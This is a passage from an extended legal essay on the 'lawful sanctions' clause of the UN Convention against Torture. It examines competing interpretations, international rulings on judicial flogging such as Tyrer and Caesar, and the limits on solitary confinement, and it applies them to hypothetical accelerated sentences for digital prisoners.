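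The ratifications fit fairly well with the idea that the clause helped persuade states with corporal punishment to join the Convention. It has 176 parties, according to the UN Treaty Collection. Libya, Yemen and Saudi Arabia all had corporal punishment in their law and joined without a reservation to Article 1. But Iran, which sat on the Commission on Human Rights in 1979, has never joined, and neither have Malaysia and Singapore, whose courts order caning.

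Herman Burgers and Hans Danelius, who both took part in the negotiations, concluded in their handbook on the Convention that the drafters had not resolved the controversy "in an unequivocal manner". The Case Matrix Network, an online service for lawyers who work on international crimes, reproduces the passage. In Karapetyan's reading, Burgers and Danelius treated the clause as a real exception to the definition of torture but left it unclear whether a sanction also had to meet international norms.

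This is probably the most reliable account of what the negotiators agreed. It doesn't settle how a judge should rule, but it weakens any argument that relies on what the drafters intended. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a judge should start with the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and the purpose of the treaty, and use the drafting history only as a supplement. Lawyers also presume that every term in a treaty has some effect. A good reading of the clause should therefore exclude some suffering from the ban, without letting a state make torture lawful by passing a statute.

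### Five terms and one prisoner

Suppose a court sends a man to prison for four years for burglary.

His four years are a *sanction* because a court imposed them as a penalty. If the officer who arrested him also beat him up to teach him a lesson, the beating was a punishment in the ordinary sense but not a sanction, because nobody with the power to sentence him had ordered it. The months he spent in a cell before the trial are harder to classify, because he had not yet been convicted of anything the state could punish. When the United States ratified the Convention, it declared that "sanctions" include both penalties from a court and other enforcement actions authorised by American law, which would presumably cover those months.

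To be *lawful*, a sanction must at least have a basis in the state's own law. If the prison lost the burglar's file and kept him for an extra month, his suffering in that month would not come from a lawful sanction on any reading. That alone would not make the month torture, because the clause only excludes suffering from the definition, and somebody would still have to prove all four elements.

Suffering *arises only from* the sanction when the sanction is its only cause. The burglar misses his daughter's first day at school only because he is in prison. But if the guards withheld her letters until he confessed to other burglaries, his distress would have a second cause, and this part of the clause would not cover it.

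Suffering is *inherent in* a sanction if the sanction could not exist without it. A prisoner, for example, can't go home in the evening or choose whom he lives with. The suffering this causes is inherent in imprisonment, which could not exist without such restrictions.

*Incidental* suffering is a side effect that often comes with a sanction but doesn't have to. For example, the man in the next cell might shout all night, or handcuffs might chafe the burglar's wrists on the way to hospital. This is the easiest term for a state to abuse, because the state could describe filthy cells or years of isolation as side effects of a lawful sentence. When the experts in Geneva discussed this problem, regional courts had already found that some prison conditions violated human rights even when the detention itself was lawful. The experts suggested the Standard Minimum Rules as a starting point for judging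 conditions, although the drafters had removed the reference to those rules from the clause.

The grammar makes the problem slightly worse, because "only" modifies "arising from" but not "inherent in" or "incidental to". Read literally, the clause excludes suffering that is incidental to a sanction from the definition of torture, even if that suffering also has other causes. A careful judge would probably apply "only" to all three phrases, so that guards could not add to the suffering and then use the prison sentence as a defence.

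In practice the clause rarely matters for incidental suffering, because torture has to be intentional and most side effects are not. It matters more for corporal punishment such as flogging, which is meant to cause pain. That pain is clearly inherent in the sanction, so a state that flogs people needs to show only that the flogging is lawful.

### Lawful under national law alone

The reading most generous to governments is that a sanction is lawful if the state's own law provides for it. The United Arab Emirates adopted this view in a declaration when it joined the Convention in 2012. Britain, whose law makes "lawful authority" a defence to torture, has defended a similar view, arguing that the law of the place where the pain was inflicted should decide what is lawful. The Committee against Torture, which monitors the Convention, criticised this position, according to the seminar's proceedings.

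There is a respectable case that the clause exempts any punishment allowed by national law. The clause does not mention international law. The drafters considered several limits and left them out, which usually means they decided against them. The American comment about other cultures shows that at least one government wanted to protect some punishments that foreigners would dislike. States that flogged people later joined without reserving the right to continue, as they might have done if they thought the clause already allowed flogging.

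Nigel Rodley, then the UN Special Rapporteur on Torture, rejected this reading in 1997 because it would make any physical punishment lawful, however cruel, as long as the state had properly enacted it. He thought it also conflicted with the Convention, which includes punishment among the purposes of torture.

On the national-law reading, the word "punishing" would still have an effect, because it would cover the officer who beat up the burglar. But it would be odd for a treaty to require the state to prosecute an officer who gave a thief ten lashes in the police station, while allowing it to pay another officer to give him a hundred in the town square.

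Rodley also relied on the rule that a state can't use its national law to excuse a breach of international law. But the United Arab Emirates could answer that there is no breach to excuse, because "lawful" in the treaty refers to national law. The rule applies only once somebody has shown that "lawful" means more than lawful under national law, so the case against the Emirates' reading rests mainly on the argument about the treaty's purpose.

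Other states have objected to the Emirati declaration on that basis. In 2013, Austria and Belgium complained that its reference to national law was too general to show what the Emirates had agreed to, and that the declaration was incompatible with the object and purpose of the Convention. The declaration also goes beyond any reading of the clause, because it excludes lawful sanctions from ill-treatment as well as from torture, while the clause applies only to torture.

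The United States takes a position in between. It relies on its own law to identify sanctions, but it also declared that a state could not use its domestic sanctions to defeat the Convention's purpose of prohibiting torture. The declaration allows for a limit outside domestic law but does not specify it.

### Lawful under international law as well

The Netherlands and Luxembourg declared that a sanction must be lawful under both national and international law. Most of the experts take a similar view. Rodley's predecessor wrote in a 1988 report that international law ultimately determines whether a practice is lawful, and the seminar in Geneva reached the same conclusion. In a passage from the Case Matrix Network, the legal scholar Andrew Byrnes calls it "the better view" that a measure must meet both standards. A manual by the Asia Pacific Forum, a network of national human rights institutions,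 gives the same rule.

The clause doesn't contain the word "international", but this is not a strong objection because it doesn't contain "national" either. When a treaty says only "lawful", it is natural to ask first which actions the law of treaties would allow. The Vienna Convention also requires judges to take account of other rules of international law that bind the parties. For most states, these include the ban on cruel punishment in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Switzerland warned in its 1978 comments that the new torture convention must not weaken the Covenant.

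One weakness of this reading is that international law has no complete list of forbidden penalties. The experts in Geneva admitted that these penalties are neither well defined nor agreed upon, and gave the death penalty as an obvious example. Europe was moving towards a complete ban, while the United States had ratified the Convention on the understanding that international law allowed executions. A judge could accept this reading and still not know whether a particular sanction was lawful.

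The clause could also become empty. The Convention is itself part of international law. If a sanction is lawful only when it isn't torture under the Convention, the clause means only that torture excludes whatever isn't torture. To avoid this, a judge has to find the sanction unlawful under some other rule, such as the Covenant or the Geneva Conventions' ban on corporal punishment of prisoners of war.

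### Rodley's test

Rodley suggested a more definite standard, arguing that the clause must refer to practices "widely accepted as legitimate by the international community", such as imprisonment, which almost every penal system uses. Wide acceptance is not enough, because the UN Special Rapporteur on Torture also required imprisonment to meet basic international standards, including the Standard Minimum Rules. A prison term in a flooded cellar would therefore not count as a lawful sanction.

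The UN Special Rapporteur on Torture contrasted imprisonment with stoning, flogging and amputation. Everyone would agree that these acts were unlawful if the police used them in an interrogation, and he could not accept that a court order made them lawful. He answered the objection that religious law requires such punishments by saying that Islamic scholars disagree about this, and that the great majority of states in the Organization of the Islamic Conference did not have corporal punishment in their laws. This is a good answer, because it shows that flogging failed his test even among the states most often said to support it.

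The test gives the clause a clear effect, since it keeps imprisonment out of the definition of torture, and it prevents a single parliament from legalising torture. But the phrase "widely accepted" is Rodley's, not the drafters'. The test also makes lawfulness depend partly on popularity. Flogging was common in Europe two hundred years ago, and a jurist who applied the test then might have approved of it.

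A new penalty would have the opposite problem. When courts first used electronic tags in the 1980s, hardly any country had them, although most offenders would much rather wear a tag than go to prison. Rodley could have answered that states already accept restrictions on liberty, and a tag is only a milder one. That seems right, but someone then has to decide which accepted practice a new penalty resembles and whether it is milder. Roache suspects that people often call a punishment humane because they are used to it, which is a fair criticism of this test too.

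### Is his argument circular?

Rodley had a second argument, which does not depend on what is widely accepted. It can be set out in four steps:

1. International law prohibits cruel, inhuman or degrading punishment, whatever the clause excludes from the definition of torture.
2. If that prohibition covers any punishment at all, it covers penalties such as flogging and amputation.
3. A punishment that international law prohibits is unlawful.
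4. Therefore, these penalties cannot be "lawful sanctions".

Rodley argued that flogging is unlawful because it is cruel, and he thought it was cruel because of what it does to people, as his comparison with interrogation shows. The argument isn't circular, since somebody could accept that reason without having any view about the clause. In his second step, he challenges the other side to name a cruel punishment if flogging isn't one. A government could try to answer by naming something worse, such as crucifixion, so this step needs more support than he gave it there.

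A judge who uses only the Convention has to reason in a circle. Article 16 covers ill-treatment that does "not amount to torture", so the judge has to decide whether a flogging is torture before applying the article. To decide that, the judge has to know whether the flogging is a lawful sanction, which on Rodley's argument requires deciding whether it is ill-treatment.

The judge can avoid this circularity by starting with the Covenant. Article 7 bans both torture and ill-treatment, so the judge doesn't have to decide first which one the flogging is, and it contains no lawful-sanctions clause. If the flogging violates the Covenant, it is unlawful, and the Convention's lawful-sanctions clause does not protect it. The judge can then return to the Convention, under which the flogging is torture if the pain was severe enough and ill-treatment under Article 16 if it wasn't. If the state had not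 joined the Covenant, the judge could start instead with customary international law, which binds states without a treaty.

Whether the clause covers a punishment can also affect deportation. Under Article 3 of the Convention, a state must not send someone to a country where they are in danger of torture, and the drafters deliberately left other ill-treatment out of that rule. Suppose a woman faces a hundred lashes at home for adultery. If the clause covered the flogging, it would not be torture, and Article 3 would not stop another country from deporting her. On Rodley's argument, Article 3 would prevent her deportation.

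### Could the clause exclude nothing?

If every cruel sanction is unlawful, the clause seems to have no purpose, because a sanction that isn't cruel would hardly be torture anyway. An answer on the forum Law Stack Exchange, citing a 2006 article by C. E. Coracini, makes the related point that the clause may be meaningless because Article 16 would prohibit the same punishments without it.

Nowak, who later held the same UN post as Rodley, accepted this conclusion. In his 2008 commentary on the Convention, written with Elizabeth McArthur, he argued that the clause has no scope of application and "must simply be ignored" (quoted in Karapetyan). His approach protects the treaty's purpose better than the others, since a state can't abuse a clause that excludes nothing. The later edition, by Nowak, Birk and Monina, revised much of the book but kept its analysis of the drafting history.

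An obvious objection to treating the clause as empty is that lawyers should not ignore words that 176 states have accepted. Nowak's defenders could answer that the presumption against empty words can be rebutted, and that treaties sometimes include phrases mainly to reassure someone. If the clause was there to make governments comfortable about signing, it had served its purpose once they signed. This reasonably explains how an empty clause could get into a treaty, but treating the clause as empty would be unfair to a government that joined because of the reassurance.

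The clause may exclude some suffering that would otherwise count as torture. A mother sentenced to life in prison for murder may well suffer severe mental pain from knowing that she will never live with her children again. The state is responsible for this suffering and aims to punish her. If the judge also intends her to suffer for what she did, which many retributivists would approve of, the sentence seems to contain every element of torture. Most people and governments would find it absurd to call every such sentence torture, and the clause keeps them from being classified that way.

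Nowak could reply that the judge intends only to confine the prisoner and merely foresees that she will suffer. This reply works for some judges, but it fits awkwardly with punishment, which is supposed to be unpleasant. A state would be safer relying on the clause. Karapetyan reaches a similar compromise. She finds it difficult to see how lawful imprisonment could be torture, but accepts that a sentence can have serious psychological consequences, so the clause has some use. She denies only that it applies to corporal punishment.

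The best reading is therefore fairly narrow. The clause excludes the suffering that comes with a penalty that international law permits for independent reasons, even when that suffering is severe. This reading still gives the clause an effect, because it protects ordinary imprisonment from the argument about the mother, but the clause cannot make a cruel punishment lawful. The main drawback is that the clause doesn't specify which punishments are cruel, so a judge has to look to other treaties and earlier cases.

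### The Inter-American and Rome texts

The Organization of American States adopted its own torture convention in 1985, a year after the UN. Its Article 2 also excludes suffering that is inherent in lawful measures or solely their consequence, but only if those measures don't include the acts or methods that the Article describes as torture. A government therefore can't exempt a method of torture by making it lawful. The convention also leaves out the word "incidental", so it has no specific exemption for side effects such as filthy cells.

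The condition is clearer than anything in the UN clause, but taken literally, it could deny the exception to nearly every prison sentence, because Article 2's definition of torture includes pain inflicted "as a penalty" and doesn't require the pain to be severe. That can't have been the intention. The condition probably applies only to measures that use a recognisable method of torture. Article 2 treats any method intended to destroy the victim's personality or reduce their mental capacities as torture, even if it causes no pain.

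Both sides of the dispute about the UN clause can use this text. Someone who favours national law can argue that the UN's drafters could just as easily have written a limit if they had wanted one. Someone who favours international law can answer that the American states only wrote down what was already implied. Neither argument proves much, because the two treaties had different parties and negotiators.

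The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, copies the UN clause almost word for word in its definition of torture as a crime against humanity. The clause matters more there because this definition requires neither a purpose nor a public official. Without the clause, the definition could cover severe suffering intentionally caused by running an ordinary prison, at least if the suffering was part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, which every crime against humanity requires.

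The Case Matrix Network advises lawyers to look for evidence that a sanction both had a basis in national law and was consistent with international law. It quotes Machteld Boot, who wrote in a 1999 commentary that a state's authorisation of a punishment does not remove criminal responsibility for torture. The national-law reading would be especially strange in this court, because governments that commit crimes against humanity often control their parliaments and could give themselves a defence by passing a law.

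A counterargument is that the same Article of the Statute lists imprisonment "in violation of fundamental rules of international law" as a separate crime, so its drafters mentioned international law when they meant it. But it would be odd if a government that could not rely on its own law to justify imprisoning somebody could rely on it to justify torturing them. The Rome text is therefore good evidence that international lawyers by then understood "lawful" to mean more than national law, although it can't change what states agreed to in 1984.

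### The Committee's reluctance

The Committee against Torture could have clarified much of this, but for years it said almost nothing about the clause. According to Karapetyan, the Netherlands asked the Committee's members to explain it in 1990 and got no reply. She notes that the Committee sometimes dealt with corporal punishment only under Article 16, which may have been a way of avoiding the issue. In 2000 the Committee began to consider a general comment (a published statement of how it interprets the treaty) on the definition of torture. The next year the experts in Geneva advised against one, because they thought the definition served too many purposes for a single statement and that defining torture more closely might narrow the definition.

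The Committee's general comments since then have dealt with other Articles. Its view of the clause appears mainly in its reports on individual countries, where it has found that flogging and amputation breach the Convention even if national law provides for them. These findings are incompatible with the national-law reading, but they don't show whether the Committee prefers Rodley's test, Nowak's or a simpler appeal to international law.

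The Emirati declaration gave the UN Committee against Torture an opportunity to explain what suffering the clause excludes. When the Committee reviewed the country in 2022, it welcomed the government's willingness to consider withdrawing the declaration, which is still in the UN's register.

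## What has happened when states called a harsh punishment lawful?

No state has had to defend an accelerated sentence before an international court, but several have defended flogging. They often argued that their own law allowed the punishment, and a legislature would probably argue the same for a digital prisoner's sentence. Judicial corporal punishment, meaning physical punishment that a court orders, is therefore the closest tested precedent. It is imperfect because flogging is violence to the body, while an accelerated sentence would be a form of imprisonment, which nearly every legal system accepts.

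### "The public supports it"

In March 1972 Anthony Tyrer, a 15-year-old on the Isle of Man, pleaded guilty to assaulting a senior pupil at his school. The pupil had apparently reported Tyrer and three other boys for bringing in beer, and the four had been caned. A juvenile court sentenced Tyrer to three strokes of the birch, a rod made of twigs. He appealed and lost, and the police carried out the sentence that afternoon. Two policemen held him over a table with his trousers and underpants down while a third hit him. The birch began to break at the first stroke. After the last stroke, his father moved to attack one of the policemen. The strokes raised Tyrer's skin but did not cut it, and he was sore for about ten days.

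The European Court of Human Rights decided the case in *Tyrer v. The United Kingdom* (1978). The European Convention on Human Rights bans torture and "inhuman or degrading" treatment or punishment. The island's Attorney-General argued that birching did not outrage local opinion, and he had good evidence. The island's parliament had voted 31 to 1 to keep birching, and a petition in its favour had 31,000 signatures on an island with about 45,000 voters. He added that birching deterred crime and that the law regulated it closely. The police did it in private, the law limited the number of strokes and the size of the birch, and a doctor was present who could stop it.

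The judges were not persuaded, and suggested that people might value birching as a deterrent precisely because it was degrading. An effective punishment can still be degrading, and the ban has no exception for punishments that work. A punishment carried out in private can also be degrading, since someone can feel humiliated without an audience. The European Convention allowed "due regard" for local requirements in dependent territories, but the judges wanted proof that the island needed birching and did not accept popular belief as proof. Most other European states kept order without it.

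Any criminal conviction can be humiliating, but the European Court of Human Rights thought it would be absurd to call all judicial punishment degrading for that reason. To be degrading, a punishment had to cause a certain level of humiliation, beyond what punishment usually involves. Tyrer's birching met that test because the police had used institutional violence on him and treated him "as an object in the power of the authorities". Having to wait for the punishment and receiving it from strangers made it worse. The judges found the birching degrading by six votes to one. They agreed that it was neither torture nor inhuman punishment, because the suffering was not severe enough.

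The dissenting judge, Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, thought it crucial that Tyrer was a juvenile. He also doubted that judges could treat the ban as absolute without regard to the circumstances of each case. The majority considered the circumstances only to decide whether the punishment was degrading. Once they had decided it was, no local benefit could justify it.

The judgment had an effect before the law changed. Hansard (1981), the record of the British Parliament, reports that the island's First Deemster, a senior judge, told everyone who could order a birching that it now breached the European Convention. Three years after the judgment, the island had still not repealed the law.

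### "The constitution allows it"

Jamaica relied on domestic legality more directly. In 1994 a court there convicted George Osbourne of robbery, wounding and illegally possessing a firearm, and sentenced him to 15 years of hard labour and ten strokes of a tamarind switch. He complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Osbourne had not yet been whipped, so his lawyer described another prisoner's whipping. On the day before that man's release, the lawyer said, officers blindfolded him, strapped him over a barrel with his lower body bare, and whipped him in front of 25 warders.

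In *George Osbourne v. Jamaica* (2000), Jamaica defended a flogging sentence by denying any breach and pointing out that section 26 of its constitution protected the flogging laws from challenge. The UN Human Rights Committee rejected this defence, saying that a constitutional sentence can still violate the Covenant and that a state cannot use domestic law as a justification. It held that corporal punishment is cruel, inhuman and degrading however brutal the crime, but did not call it torture.

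The UN Human Rights Committee also found that Jamaica had violated Osbourne's rights by imposing the sentence, although nobody had carried it out. It told Jamaica not to whip him, to compensate him and to repeal the laws that allowed corporal punishment. The finding would be especially useful to a digital prisoner, whose lawyer might have time to challenge only the sentence itself.

Trinidad and Tobago's constitution had a similar provision, a savings clause, which protected older laws from challenge under its bill of rights. A court there sentenced Winston Caesar to 20 years of hard labour and 15 strokes of the cat-o'-nine-tails, a whip with nine knotted cords, for attempted rape. By law, the prison had six months to flog him, but it did so only in February 1998, 23 months after his appeal failed.

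Three or four times before then, guards had put Caesar in a cell overnight with other men due for a flogging. Each morning he saw the others come back badly injured, and the guards then returned him to his own cell without explanation. When his turn came, they strapped him naked to a metal frame in front of at least six people. He fainted during the flogging and spent two months in the infirmary, where he got only painkillers for his injuries.

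In *Case of Caesar v. Trinidad and Tobago* (2005), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that flogging with this whip was "a form of torture". It reasoned that the whip was designed to cause severe physical and psychological suffering, and that a law permitting such violence did not make it compatible with the American Convention on Human Rights. The law itself violated the Convention, regardless of anything the prison had done to make Caesar's experience worse. In a footnote, the judges quoted Nigel Rodley's argument that a cruel punishment can't be a "lawful sanction", though the Convention has no exception for lawful sanctions.

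Savings clauses did protect flogging laws in domestic courts. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights cites a 2002 case from the Bahamas in which the Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from several Caribbean countries, accepted that flogging was inhuman and degrading. It still upheld the flogging law because the Bahamian constitution, like Trinidad and Tobago's, had a savings clause. The Inter-American Court found that Trinidad and Tobago had also violated Caesar's right to a legal remedy, because its constitution gave him no effective way to challenge the flogging.

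This is the strongest of the four decisions, but also the least contested, because Trinidad and Tobago never appeared and nobody argued its side on whether flogging is torture. The judges did check the evidence themselves. For example, they rejected as an aggravating factor the claim that Caesar had undergone surgery only weeks before the flogging, since the operation seemed to have taken place a year earlier.

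### "It is better than prison"

In June 1999 students in Khartoum held a picnic by the river, with permission from the local authorities. Police and security agents broke it up, beat some of the students and arrested eight of them for offences against public order. According to a complaint to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the offences included kissing, wearing trousers, and dancing or sitting with men. A court convicted the eight the next day. The complaint said the women were lashed between 25 and 40 times on their bare backs, in public and with no doctor present, with a dirty wire and plastic whip that left permanent scars.

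Sudan did not dispute these facts. It argued that the students had committed crimes under Sudanese law, and that lashing them was better than detaining them because they could then continue with their normal lives. In May 2003, in *Curtis Francis Doebbler/Sudan*, the African Commission answered that no government has a right to use physical violence against people as a punishment. Recognising such a right, it said, would be "tantamount to sanctioning State sponsored torture". It found that Sudan had violated Article 5 of the African Charter, which bans torture and ill-treatment together, and asked Sudan to abolish lashing and compensate the victims. Despite its remark about torture, the Commission did not specify which part of the ban Sudan had broken.

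The complainant had also argued that Islamic law reserves lashes for grave offences and requires strict proof. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights declined to interpret Islamic law and considered only whether Sudan had complied with the Charter. That was probably wise, because a ruling that the students' behaviour was too minor for lashes would have implied that worse behaviour might deserve them.

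Sudan's second argument is almost the same as the humane case for an accelerated sentence, which would also return offenders to their families sooner. The African judges did not address the comparison with prison, but the European judges had already considered it in Tyrer's case, where birching was an alternative to detention, and held that a punishment can be degrading even if it is preferable to another one.

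An offender who would rather be birched than imprisoned could object that a ban on corporal punishment makes them worse off. The objection is weak in the Sudanese case, because the state should not have detained the students for dancing or wearing trousers either. But someone who would choose ten strokes over a just prison term of two years could reasonably raise it. The best answer is that the state controls both options. It could always make the strokes look merciful by lengthening the prison term, and it can help the offender by shortening the term instead. An accelerated sentence would therefore have to be acceptable in itself, even if ordinary prison would be worse.

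### Torture or ill-treatment?

The four decisions all went against the state, but they did not all find the same violation.

| Case | Punishment | State's main defence | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyrer, 1978 | 3 strokes of the birch | Public support and deterrence | Degrading punishment, but not torture |
| Osbourne, 2000 | 10 strokes of a tamarind switch, not yet inflicted | The constitution protected the flogging laws | Cruel, inhuman and degrading punishment |
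| Doebbler, 2003 | 25 to 40 lashes | The acts were crimes, and lashing was better than detention | Breach of a ban that covers both torture and ill-treatment |
| Caesar, 2005 | 15 strokes of the cat-o'-nine-tails | None, because the state never appeared | Torture |

None of the treaties behind these decisions has a lawful-sanctions clause, so a government could fairly say that the four bodies never had to decide what the clause means. It could also fairly say that three of them made no definite finding of torture. But the decisions matter to anyone who thinks that a lawful sanction must comply with international law. The Osbourne decision is good evidence that flogging violates the Covenant even when a national constitution protects it.

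The reasoning applies only partly to accelerated sentences. A state that ran a digital prisoner's mind a million times faster would insist that this was only imprisonment, and the African Commission's rule against physical violence would not clearly cover it, since nobody is hit. The European judges' concern about treating a person as an object fits better, because an operator who could change the speed of someone's mind would have more power over them than a policeman has over the person he is birching. But those judges also accepted that some humiliation is a normal part of punishment, and a state would argue that the added years are normal in the same way.

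### Saudi Arabia and the Committee against Torture

The Committee against Torture does apply a treaty with the lawful-sanctions clause, but in its early years it did little to enforce the ban on corporal punishment. Karapetyan reports that Mexico's delegation did not answer a question about the exclusion of legitimate sanctions from Mexico's definition of torture, and that Afghanistan and Tunisia left questions about corporal punishment largely unanswered. The Committee did not press them. It became firmer in 1997, when it recommended that Namibia promptly abolish corporal punishment. In 2001 it found that caning in Zambia violated Article 16, the ban on ill-treatment, regardless of the cane's length.

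Saudi Arabia was a harder case because it openly defended flogging and amputation. It had joined the Convention against Torture but not the Covenant, so the Osbourne decision did not bind it even indirectly. *Conclusions and recommendations of the Committee against Torture, Saudi Arabia* (2002) records that the Committee examined the country's first report in May 2002. The Saudi delegation said that judges and doctors supervised corporal punishment and took account of the offender's health. The Committee also noted an assurance that courts did not impose these punishments on minors, according to a passage reproduced in End Corporal Punishment's *Committee Against Torture, session 28 (2002)*.

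Medical supervision is a safeguard because a doctor may stop a flogging before it kills someone, but the purpose of the flogging is still to hurt. In Caesar's case, the prison doctor took his blood pressure and told the officers to go ahead. A state could monitor a digital prisoner far more closely than any doctor can monitor a human one, but if the centuries of imprisonment were themselves cruel, careful monitoring would only ensure that the prisoner served them all.

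The Committee concluded that flogging and amputation were "not in conformity with the Convention", as quoted by the Case Matrix Network. This clearly went against the Saudi position, though the wording was vague. The anti-torture organisation OMCT (2002) complained that the Committee had not clarified whether such punishments could amount to torture. According to the meeting record of the UN Committee against Torture, the Saudi delegate, Mr Al-Madi, called the finding unacceptable and objected that the Committee's concerns seemed to come from a single organisation, Amnesty International. This was a poor objection to the finding on corporal punishment, because his own delegation had explained how the state carried it out. It might have been a good objection to disputed allegations of abuse in custody.

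The UN Committee against Torture did not review Saudi Arabia again until 2016. Felice Gaer, a Committee member, asked whether the government had taken steps to prohibit flogging and amputation, according to Dawn's *UN urges Saudi Arabia to halt flogging, amputations* (2016). Members also asked the government to replace existing sentences with ones that met international standards, as UN Geneva (2016) reported. This time the Committee wrote that the corporal punishments in Saudi law "amount to torture and cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment".

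The Committee did not say which of these punishments were torture and which were only ill-treatment, or explain why the clause didn't apply to "penalties provided by law". A lawyer for a digital prisoner could cite the Committee's conclusion but would have to supply the reasoning.

By November 2024 the Committee had made 114 observations or recommendations on corporal punishment to 86 states, according to End Corporal Punishment. That total includes those about punishment in schools and homes, so it does not show how many of the states had courts that ordered floggings. The Committee's findings have authority because it is the treaty's own monitoring body, but a state that ignores them faces little more than further criticism.

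### The American position

When the United States ratified the Convention in 1994, it declared that domestic sanctions could not "defeat the object and purpose of the Convention". Its immigration regulations count the death penalty as a lawful sanction but likewise exclude "sanctions that defeat the purpose of the Convention Against Torture to prohibit torture".

American immigration judges use the regulation when someone facing deportation fears being tortured as punishment in another country. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied it in *Nuru v. Gonzales* (2005).

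The Sudanese army tortured Abdalla Nuru, one of its soldiers, for opposing the government's war in the south, and he feared it would do so again if he returned to Sudan. The court held that a government cannot exempt torture from the Convention by authorising it as a punishment under domestic law. Otherwise, the Convention would not protect anyone a state accused of a crime.

This is a clear rejection of the national-law defence by a court that did have to apply the clause. It is less helpful on what makes a sanction torture, because whipping a soldier for his opinions is an easier case than most imprisonment. In *Matter of J-E-* (2002), the Board of Immigration Appeals considered Haiti's practice of detaining deported criminals indefinitely in terrible conditions. It treated the detention policy as a lawful sanction and found no proof that the authorities intended the conditions to cause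 severe suffering. A state with accelerated sentences would rather be compared to Haiti's detention policy than to flogging, and would argue that it too was only detaining people.

### Which states still use these punishments?

The international bodies that considered the defence that national law allows a punishment have rejected it. Some countries have given up these punishments, but others still use them. The Inter-American judges listed Anguilla, the Cayman Islands, the British Virgin Islands, South Africa and Kenya among those that abolished corporal punishment between 1997 and 2003. Pakistan abolished whipping for most crimes in 1996 but kept it for offences with fixed penalties under Islamic law. In 2020 Saudi Arabia's Supreme Court told judges to replace flogging with fines or prison where they had discretion over the sentence, a substantial change that still left the fixed religious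 penalties in place.

Courts elsewhere still ordered these punishments in 2025. Singapore, Malaysia and Brunei cane offenders. Officials in the Indonesian province of Aceh publicly caned men for having sex with other men. Afghan courts ordered public floggings, which the Taliban had brought back after returning to power. Iran flogs and amputates. Amnesty International reported that Iranian authorities cut off the fingers of three men in July 2025.

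In November 2025, Singapore's parliament extended caning to people convicted of scams, requiring at least six strokes and allowing up to 24. The government defended this as a deterrent to a crime that costs its citizens large sums, and it limits caning to men under 50 whom a doctor has found fit. The Isle of Man made much the same arguments in 1978. But Singapore has not accepted any treaty under which a court like the one in Tyrer's case could hear a complaint. Its Court of Appeal ruled in 2015 that caning was not severe enough to count as torture. The European judges had reached the same conclusion about three strokes of the birch, but Singapore's cane can break the skin, so the comparison does not help the government much.

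The Taliban defend flogging on religious rather than practical grounds. The UN mission in Afghanistan has recorded the floggings and called for them to stop. In reply to the mission's 2023 report on corporal punishment, the Taliban's foreign ministry said that the government had to follow Islamic law wherever it conflicted with international human rights law. The UN Special Rapporteur on Torture had already answered that argument in 1997, insisting that states must apply religious law in a way that avoids painful corporal punishment in practice. Afghanistan has belonged to the Convention since 1987 and made no exception for religious punishments when it joined.

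## What limits does human rights law place on long or isolated imprisonment?

Even if a digital prisoner's sentence counts as ordinary imprisonment, it is not automatically a lawful sanction, because Nigel Rodley's test also required prisons to meet basic international standards. Human rights law limits how a state may hold someone and how long it may do so without reconsidering. Most of these limits are set in hours, days or years, and the people who chose them assumed that time passes at the same rate for prisoners as for everyone else.

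### Fifteen days alone

Rule 44 of the UN General Assembly's *United Nations Standard Minimum Rules for the Treatment of Prisoners* (2016), known as the Nelson Mandela Rules, defines solitary confinement as holding a prisoner for 22 hours or more a day "without meaningful human contact". Rule 43 bans solitary confinement that is indefinite or lasts more than 15 days in a row. Rule 45 allows shorter periods only when the case is exceptional and nothing else will work. Even then, the isolation must end as soon as it can, and somebody independent must be able to review it. It also forbids solitary confinement "by virtue of a prisoner's sentence", so a court could not order even one day of it as the punishment for a crime.

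The ban on isolation as a sentence may be the hardest limit to meet in Roache's upload scenario. If a court ordered 1,000 years without providing other minds running at the prisoner's speed, it would be imposing solitary confinement as the sentence. Another emulation would probably count as human contact, since it could hold a real conversation and care about the prisoner's answers, but a scripted character with no mind would not.

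The Rules are not binding. The General Assembly emphasised this when it adopted them, and allowed states to adapt them to their own legal systems. Judges and monitoring bodies still use them as a guide to what binding treaties mean by "inhuman" or "degrading".

### What isolation does to people

The foreword to Sharon Shalev's *Mapping Solitary Confinement* (2024) lists names that prisons use for isolation, including "the hole", "special care unit" and "calming down room", and describes the risk of torture and ill-treatment in these places as high.

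The psychologist Craig Haney interviewed 100 randomly chosen men in the isolation unit of California's Pelican Bay prison. In his results, published in 2003, 91% reported anxiety and 70% felt close to a breakdown. Haney had no comparison group, so his figures don't show how many of these men would have been just as anxious in an ordinary cell.

In 2000, a Danish team led by Henrik Steen Andersen published a comparison of 133 people whom the authorities had isolated before trial and 95 whom they had not. In the isolated group, 28% developed a psychiatric disorder in prison, compared with 15% of the others. Most of these were adjustment disorders, meaning unusually strong distress after a stressful change.

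In a 2014 study, Fatos Kaba and colleagues examined the medical records of 244,699 stays in New York City's jails. Only 7.3% of the stays included solitary confinement, but those stays accounted for 53.3% of all acts of self-harm. After the researchers adjusted for age, ethnicity, serious mental illness and length of stay, people who had been in solitary were still about 6.9 times as likely to harm themselves. Some prisoners may harm themselves to get out of isolation. If so, the figure overstates how much mental illness isolation causes, but it still suggests that those prisoners were desperate to leave.

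A study in Colorado found much less harm. Maureen O'Keefe and colleagues followed 247 men for a year, some in isolation, some in ordinary prisons and some in a psychiatric prison, and had them fill in questionnaires every few months. They reported in 2010 that the isolated men did not deteriorate faster than the others. Critics objected that men in the comparison groups had also spent time in isolation, and that prisoners may hide their symptoms. These objections are reasonable, but the study is still a reason not to assume that everyone breaks down.

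On balance, the evidence supports a strict limit on isolation, but it does not show a threshold at day 15. Juan Méndez, who later held Rodley's UN post, proposed the 15-day limit in 2011. He admitted that any such line was arbitrary, and chose 15 days because the research suggested that some of the psychological damage could become irreversible by then. Nobody has studied isolation lasting centuries.

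### A life sentence needs a review

The main limits on the length of imprisonment come from the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind the 46 members of the Council of Europe. In *Vinter and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2013), three murderers challenged their whole life orders. Under British policy, the government would release such prisoners only if they were terminally ill or seriously incapacitated. The court ruled by 16 votes to one that this violated the ban on inhuman or degrading punishment, according to its press release, *Whole life orders should include the possibility of review* (2013).

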